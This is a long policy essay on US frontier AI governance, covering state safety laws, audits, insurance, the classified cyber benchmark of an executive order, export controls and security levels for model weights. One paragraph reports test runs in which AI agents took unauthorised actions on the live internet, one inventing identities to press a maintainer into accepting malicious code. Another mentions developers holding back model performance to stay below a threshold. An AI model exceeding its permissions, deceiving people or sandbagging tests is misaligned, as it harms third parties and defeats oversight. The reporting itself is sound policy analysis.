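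The centre also lacks a permanent head. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. Such turnover matters more in a body that works by agreement, because companies have to trust the people there with unreleased models that lack safeguards.

In August Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre still publishes some work. The incident practices came out in October, as did a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In late November the latest assessment on the centre's page was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. The public has little idea of what the centre has found in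 American models.

The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The US highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI can run the equivalent of a crash test if the AI developer agrees, but it can't set a binding standard.

Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The details are uncertain because both spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret. He argues that the public should hear the reasons for such decisions.

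Others think, with some reason, that closeness to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An office with $10 million and no power to compel anyone needs powerful backing to get other agencies to share what they know about attackers and to make developers take unwelcome results seriously. A fully independent centre would not prevent much misuse if companies could ignore it.

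The arrangement would be less worrying if the centre published its results, even if it kept the detailed material on weapons confidential. Outside experts could then spot weak tests or conclusions the data did not support. While the reports remain unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether political influence has changed a finding, and even an honest favourable result will be harder to believe.

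## State laws, the White House accord and outside auditors

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Each law also refers to technical standards, but the American standard that would fit best, INCITS 594202x, is not finished.

### Laws that refer to unwritten standards

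California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same clause but requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", according to the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the Californian wording.

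None of the three laws names a standard. Legislators could not cite a document that did not exist, and the open wording means they need not amend the laws when a committee publishes something better. But the clause only requires a description, so a developer that follows no standard on catastrophic risk could probably comply by explaining that it found none suitable.

The dates in the table come from AGORA, from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

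| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model.

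All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do so by, for example, giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Information does not count if the public can get it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a textbook. This exception partly settles what a model should be compared against, which the company frameworks leave open. A developer cannot excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

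In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement about its compliance. Only the attorney general can bring the case. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a government technology supplier. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered, while the EU can fine providers up to 3 per cent of theirs.

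A state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for choosing a high limit on risk, so a vague promise is safer for the developer than a precise one. The developer can also change its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53, which was already in force, does not forbid such a change but requires the developer to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

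Voluntary federal guidance could also become binding under these laws. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal text, and violating it would violate state law. In Illinois, the federal text would also have to require comparable outside audits, which NIST's voluntary guidance does not.

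### The first required audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the engrossed text, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

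The rules that the auditor checks include a duty for the developer to follow its own framework. That framework therefore becomes the main yardstick, as a firm's own criteria do in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these mostly cover how to gather and report evidence and do not define a safe model.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire these auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the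 framework as voluntary and flexible in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, so the auditors that the state approves will not necessarily use the same tests. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards and stricter ones, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the signed law has no such commission.

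A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. A California Legislature analysis of a 2025 version quotes the bill's author comparing AI audits to financial audits. The comparison is useful, but financial auditors can check accounts against detailed accounting rules. AI auditors have no similar rules for catastrophic risk, and the registry will not create them.

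### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) lists four commitments by the companies:

1. to introduce robust internal controls that monitor what their AI can do
2. to set up internal teams for this work
3. to work with independent outside auditors
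4. to form an independent committee that oversees the teams.

In early December the companies met government officials to discuss next steps. They committed to setting up the teams and hiring the auditors by the end of 2026, and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee will also assess whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), though Trump has called it "morally binding". It provides for no fine or ban on release, and some companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. Still, if the signatories keep to their schedule, their auditors will start work a year before Illinois requires any and before California has to publish its criteria.

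In October, Trump announced a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He and the National Cyber Director also lead a working group on the accord. The force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on subjects including biosecurity and the control and accountability of models.

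Without new rules, the warning depends on informal pressure, for instance through government contracts. State law might help a little. California prohibits developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to have passed an audit that never took place could face a penalty.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs criteria for passing that are precise enough for a second auditor to apply in the same way. "The developer shall repeat its biological evaluation before each major release" is precise enough, but "The developer shall have adequate safeguards" is too vague unless another document defines "adequate."

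The Illinois text also gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. These are sensible precautions for material on pathogens, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work. The text refers to materials and does not mention the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to test a version without safeguards, as the government's testers often do, might have to argue that this was necessary.

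The third requirement is independence. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. California's criteria for approved auditors must address similar conflicts. Yet under both laws the developer can choose and pay its auditor. Few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois rule, so losing one client could be serious for a specialist auditing firm, and a lenient auditor might find it easier to keep its clients. Illinois could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning auditors or requiring developers to change them every few years, but its law does neither.

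Finally, someone has to be responsible if the auditor is careless. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results, but the act's penalties apply to developers. California will be able to suspend or remove approved auditors for misrepresentation, poor documentation or lapses in cybersecurity. This threatens an auditor's business but doesn't make the auditor pay for harm that results from its carelessness. Under full liability, few firms would accept the work, because none could afford to compensate the victims of an epidemic.

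### One model, two findings

Suppose a developer's framework promises to release a model only with "adequate safeguards against biological misuse". In a test with 1,000 differently worded dangerous requests, the developer's filter blocked 980. The developer hires one auditor and a large customer hires another, and both auditors receive the same file.

The first auditor counts how many requests the filter stops. Her firm considers a filter adequate if it stops at least 95 per cent of them. This one stopped 98 per cent, so she finds the safeguards adequate.

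The second auditor measures the chance of success per attacker. He assumes that someone who wants a weapon will not give up after one refusal, and considers a filter adequate if a person who tries 50 times has at most a 10 per cent chance of getting an answer. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, and the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate.

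Neither auditor has made a mistake. The developer could object that it closes an account after three blocked requests, so any one account has only about a 6 per cent chance of getting an answer. The second auditor would then have to decide whether the attacker can open more accounts, since 17 accounts would again allow about 50 attempts. The first auditor might add, rightly, that one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon.

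Both reports could meet the Illinois requirement to describe the auditor's methods. If the developer does not redact that description, a careful reader might see why the reports differ. But the developer is likely to hire the first auditor again, and the Illinois attorney general would struggle to show that the developer had broken its promise when a qualified auditor had found otherwise.

A shared criterion would have to specify whether to count requests or attackers, how much time and how many accounts the attacker has, which answers count as a success, and what the pass mark is. A standards committee could settle everything except the pass mark, which is a decision for legislators or a regulator.

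### The market route through insurance

Insurers could require audits without waiting for legislation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has its own standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A business that passes an audit against such a standard could find it easier or cheaper to insure its agents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a market might work. It recommends that insurers consider which standards a customer has been audited against and use the audit report to speed up their own assessment. The lead author works for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers took this advice, though the paper's many contributors also include people from large insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers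 founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity.

Insurance works well for frequent, moderate losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 2 per cent chance per year that an agent makes a mistake costing $100,000. The insurer expects 200 claims, or $20 million, so it can charge each business $2,000 plus its own costs and profit. If the mistakes are independent, the number of claims will be between about 170 and 230 in roughly 19 years out of 20, so losses are unlikely to be much higher than expected. The insurer also soon learns which precautions reduce claims and can offer discounts for them.

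AI agents already make this insurance model harder to apply in two ways. First, their mistakes may not be independent, because three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If a defect in one model caused the same $100,000 loss at 3,000 of the insured businesses, the insurer would owe $300 million, 15 times its normal annual claims. Second, the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, a 64-fold increase in two years, so claims from two years ago are a poor guide to what agents will do next year. Trout and colleagues propose using tests of current systems instead of past claims, but insurers would then need good tests, and agreed tests if they wanted to compare customers.

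Catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would cause $100 billion in damage. If such an attack happens every 100 years on average, the fair premium is $1 billion a year for the whole industry, but if it happens every 1,000 years, the fair premium is $100 million. Insurers have no record of past attacks from which to estimate the frequency. Even an insurer that correctly charged $1 billion a year would have collected only $5 billion if the attack came at the end of the fifth year. It would go bankrupt, and most victims would get little.

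For these risks, Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could jointly own a mutual insurer. Investors could also buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a defined disaster occurs, and governments could cover losses above a certain amount, as the United States does for terrorism insurance. A mutual might also improve safety, because each developer would have a financial reason to watch the others. But these arrangements mainly determine who pays, and a government guarantee could make developers less careful if it were free. The standards that insurers develop for everyday losses from agents may therefore do little about biological weapons.

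### Should a standard protect a developer in court?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. An early draft of SB 813 contained a limited one, according to the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a private body approved by the state had certified a model, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Victims could still have won, but only by producing enough evidence to overturn the presumption.

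The signed law is more cautious. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability. SB 53 and the engrossed text of SB 315 also leave existing legal remedies in place, so a developer that has published and followed its framework can still be sued for negligence.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, shows how a safe harbour could draw on rules from elsewhere. Under the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would count as complying with one of the bill's provisions if it agreed to be bound by requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Certain agreements with a federal agency could also qualify it. A company could thus have used a code with limited legal effect in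 Europe to help establish compliance in Illinois.

Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies need a reason to adopt voluntary standards. A developer that would get no legal benefit from an audit costing millions may skip it, especially as an unfavourable report could help a plaintiff. Clear rules also help smaller companies and their insurers, who otherwise have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable.

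The main objection is that the protection would be only as good as the standard. The developer in the example of the two auditors could have been certified by the first auditor's firm. Under the early draft of SB 813, the victims of an attack would then have started at a disadvantage because her firm counted requests instead of attackers. Under the signed law, the court can consider her finding and hear from experts who share the second auditor's view. A safe harbour also gives companies a strong reason to keep the standard easy to meet, and removes much of their reason to do more than it requires.

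Liability is a weak deterrent for the worst disasters. A developer with $10 billion in assets that causes $100 billion in damage can pay only a tenth of it, so the other $90 billion does not affect its decisions. This strengthens the case for prevention through standards and audits. It may also support offering developers some legal protection in return, because the public would be giving up a remedy that would not have covered the full damage. But that trade is reasonable only if the standard sets a limit on risk and an outsider tests the model against it. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's code of practice set no such limit, so for now California's rule of treating an audit as one piece of evidence among others is the better choice.

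## Executive Order 14409 and classified testing of cyber capabilities

Illinois will make frontier developers publish at least a redacted copy of each audit. By contrast, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs security agencies to measure how well AI models can hack into computers, using a classified benchmark and a classified threshold.

In April, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The model had already identified thousands of them in major operating systems and web browsers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

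### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. A model whose cyber capabilities pass the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order does not describe the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others.

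Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", which get early access to the model so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

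The section closes with a limit. Nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

| Step | Who decides | Does it need the developer's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | NSA director, after consulting other officials | No |
| Designate a model as covered | NSA director, after consulting other officials | No |
| Give the government early access | Developer | Yes |
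| Choose trusted partners | Developer and government together | Yes |
| Release the model to the public | Developer | Yes |

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), objects that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse or contest the "covered" label. He is right about the order's text, which also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. But the NSA can test a model without the developer's help only if the model is already on sale or the agency has it for some other reason. The order also attaches no duty or penalty to the label. The practical risk for a developer is that customers or other officials might treat the label as a warning.

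The order is therefore meant to give defenders a head start, not to keep dangerous models off the market. Suppose a model can find a flaw in the software that runs a water utility's pumps. If the utility gets the model in March and the public gets it in May, the utility and its supplier have two months to find and repair the flaw. To support this work, Section 2 sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

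### When the 30 days run

In the order, the 30-day period runs before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be much earlier than public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes this correctly. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release, as in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

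Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to 40 banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, government access could begin on 30 January, 30 days before the companies receive the model. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, access could begin only on 1 April, when the companies would already have been using the model for a month. A careless employee at any of them could have let an attacker in during that time.

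Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms of the order, though the framework itself may be stricter. The order does not require the developer to wait for the results, and it sets no interval between release to the partners and release to the public. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, and that gaps will remain if major developers do not participate or the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

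### Why CBRN misuse is outside the benchmark

The benchmark assesses only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not be "covered" under the order, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. CAISI can test for chemical and biological misuse under its own agreements, and there is separate classified work on nuclear risk, but a bad result in either would not make a model covered.

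The most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, so a model the government receives because of its hacking ability may well have dangerous biological knowledge too. Section 3 does not expressly limit the agencies to cyber tests once they have access, but it allows the framework to restrict how they use the model, and those restrictions are not public.

Adding biological questions to the benchmark would not be enough to extend the scheme to biological weapons. Early access to a model helps in cybersecurity because a supplier can fix a software flaw and send the fix to every customer. A hospital that gets a model two months early has no comparable way to make its patients immune to a disease. For biological misuse, the useful responses to a bad test result are stronger safeguards or a delayed release, and section 3 does not give the government power to require either.

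### What is known about the framework

The White House declared the framework complete on 3 August 2026, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official replied that the government did not have to "broadcast" something merely because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

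Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a 4 August meeting about it. Press coverage on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group, describes the six large companies as taking part in the process. But a company can attend a meeting and read the rules without handing over a model.

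Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not name the companies it was talking to or say whether any had provided an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating.

As of early December, the government does not appear to have publicly designated any model as covered. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI placed it at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. People outside the process can debate whether that definition is too lax or too strict, but they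 cannot compare it with the NSA's threshold.

In early August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This leaves a serious gap. A developer cannot withdraw such a model once people have copies, so testing before release would be more useful for it than for a model that stays on the company's own servers. The administration also wants American open models to spread around the world in competition with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued for this on the day developers learned of the exclusion, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

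Cairncross also defended the informal approach in general, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, and that government and companies need a flexible structure for exchanging information. Tests do go out of date quickly, but the White House could revise a published framework as often as a secret one.

### Export controls and the release of GPT-5.6

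The government put more pressure on developers through measures outside the voluntary scheme than through the scheme itself. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. It lifted them on 30 June. Harris and Cho give these dates in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis.

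The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Officials had become alarmed about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Defense One reported that even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

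Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, a source told Axios on 25 June (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released a limited preview the next day and gave the government the names of the participants. It described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by teiss that he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers."

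The limits ended on 8 July, and the public got access to the model a day later. A White House official denied that the administration had approved the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies (*Scoop*, 2026).

Critics with different politics see this as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls starkly contradict the order. However, the order's bar on licensing is narrower than the claim of contradiction suggests. It applies only to what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department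 could use export law without breaching the order. The order does not address whether export law properly extends to a chatbot's foreign users.

The critics have a stronger case that OpenAI's decision was not fully voluntary. The request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market, and any sensible company would have taken it as more than a suggestion. But "licensing system" makes the process sound more formal than it was. A developer applying for a licence would normally know the criteria, the deadline and how to appeal, and OpenAI apparently had none of these. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy", which seems more accurate.

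The episode also shows the limits of certificates and voluntary tests. The Commerce Department removed two leading models from public use within hours. A government would want that power if a model were about to help someone cause a catastrophe, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But in February the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Without a published test result or a stated criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commerce Department's action was a justified emergency measure or a continuation of that dispute.

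### Secret tests and published tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes results from its own cyber tests. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed a simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

The institute reported nine successes in twenty attempts across the two versions. If those successes had fallen at random between the versions, the newer one would have had six or more about 18 per cent of the time. The results are consistent with rapid improvement, but a cautious reader would want more attempts before concluding that the ability had doubled. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with staff watching for intruders.

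In August the institute disclosed that during 10 of 122 test runs, agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, Nextgov reported. Other laboratories could learn from the disclosure that their own test environments might leak. Officials running a classified programme could warn the developers involved in a similar incident but might not warn anyone else.

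There is still a good case for keeping parts of such a test secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but acknowledges that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A realistic benchmark might also include unpatched software flaws.

The government faced a similar problem on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that protects communications and payments. AI developers had made discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Naming them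 could have directed attackers to the systems before their owners had upgraded.

The NSA could handle its benchmark in much the same way. It has strong reasons to hide the tasks but much weaker ones to hide the results. An attacker would learn little from "completed 6 of 10 simulated network attacks" except that the model is good at hacking, which its developer will often have announced already. Publishing the exact threshold is harder to justify, because a developer that knew it might hold back a model's performance in tests to stay just below it. But a general description of the threshold, such as the ability to attack a well-protected network without human help, would let the public judge whether the government was worried about the right things without giving away the tasks.

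### Who checks the NSA

The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director right after mentioning both the threshold and the designation of models, so the phrase could refer to either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to give the director authority over both, and objects that the same official then sets the standard and judges models by it. No expert outside the process could catch a mistake.

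The NSA could misclassify a model while acting in good faith. Suppose it counted a model as covered if the model completed a simulated attack in at least half of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would have about a 37 per cent chance of reaching five successes and being wrongly designated. A more dangerous model, with a true rate of 60 per cent, would have about a 17 per cent chance of falling short. With 100 attempts, the chance of either error would be about 3 per cent or less. A competent outside reviewer would quickly see that ten attempts were too few, but only with access to the test design.

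The NSA may judge the models' risks well, but it is not a disinterested examiner, because it also wants the models for its own operations. It already uses versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One. A presidential directive of 5 June tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

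The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. They work mainly for government sponsors under agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would take extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

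These centres would probably catch technical errors like the one in the example. They would be independent of the companies, unlike auditors whom developers choose and pay. But their main sponsor would be the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that relied on the department for most of its income might hesitate to report that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place. It also could not reassure the public if its findings stayed classified.

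Congress could provide a check from outside the department. Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. An annual public report could state how many models the NSA had tested, how many it had designated and how often the outside assessors disagreed, without revealing any of the tasks. Such a report would be especially useful now that CAISSI publishes less about American models.

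### Criteria for trusted partners

A bank that gets a covered model two months before its competitors can repair its own systems first and may find other profitable uses for the model. The government helps decide who gets early access, but the order sets no criteria beyond the general aims of innovation and security. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that this could allow officials to act against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting early access before an election while the other does not. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the list of partners is not public.

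Allies are also uncertain whether foreign governments can qualify as partners. When Axios asked in August, the White House and the European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond. A flaw in American software is as dangerous in a hospital in Lyon as in an American one, so excluding allies would leave many of the same systems exposed.

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what a partner does. Such criteria might require, for example, that a company run a service that at least a million people depend on, be able to install urgent patches within a week, and keep records of everyone who uses the model. A rejected utility could then see which condition it had failed. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, so the security argument for secrecy hardly applies to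 them. The partners' names are more sensitive, because thieves who had them would know where to look for access to an unreleased model.

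## Security levels for protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model indefinitely, whereas one who gets into a trusted partner's account loses access once somebody closes it. Most safeguards against misuse run on the developer's own computers, so a thief with the weights also escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and bans. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but anyone who has them can remove it with further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of openly released ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

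Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reports that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a thief could generate a million words for under $7. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

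In the example of the two auditors, the developer's filter blocked 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests. It wouldn't block any requests from someone who had a copy of the weights, so even the favourable finding holds only as long as nobody steals them.

### Certificates that name no attacker

Companies usually show that they take security seriously with ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard for information security, and the firm sets its own scope and chooses its own controls, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. SOC 2, which is common in the United States, is an accountant's report on whether a service provider's controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One type of report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and the other whether they worked over a period of months.

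Either document helps a customer check whether a supplier cancels former employees' passwords, but neither specifies which attackers the controls should keep out. A developer that plans for criminals who send fraudulent emails could get the same certificate as one that plans for a foreign intelligence service.

RAND sees a wider trend behind this, in which general security frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. As a result, organisations can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of good security. Letting a firm set its own requirements is reasonable when it bears the loss from misjudging the threat, but less so when the public could bear that loss.

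### The five levels

RAND's alternative defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system should withstand. To develop them, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
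| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for all work with the weights, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
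| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals and insiders may have no defence against those eight.

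The limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than text. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for roughly 17,000 words of answers every second, but copying the whole model would take about 230 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too harmful to legitimate work.

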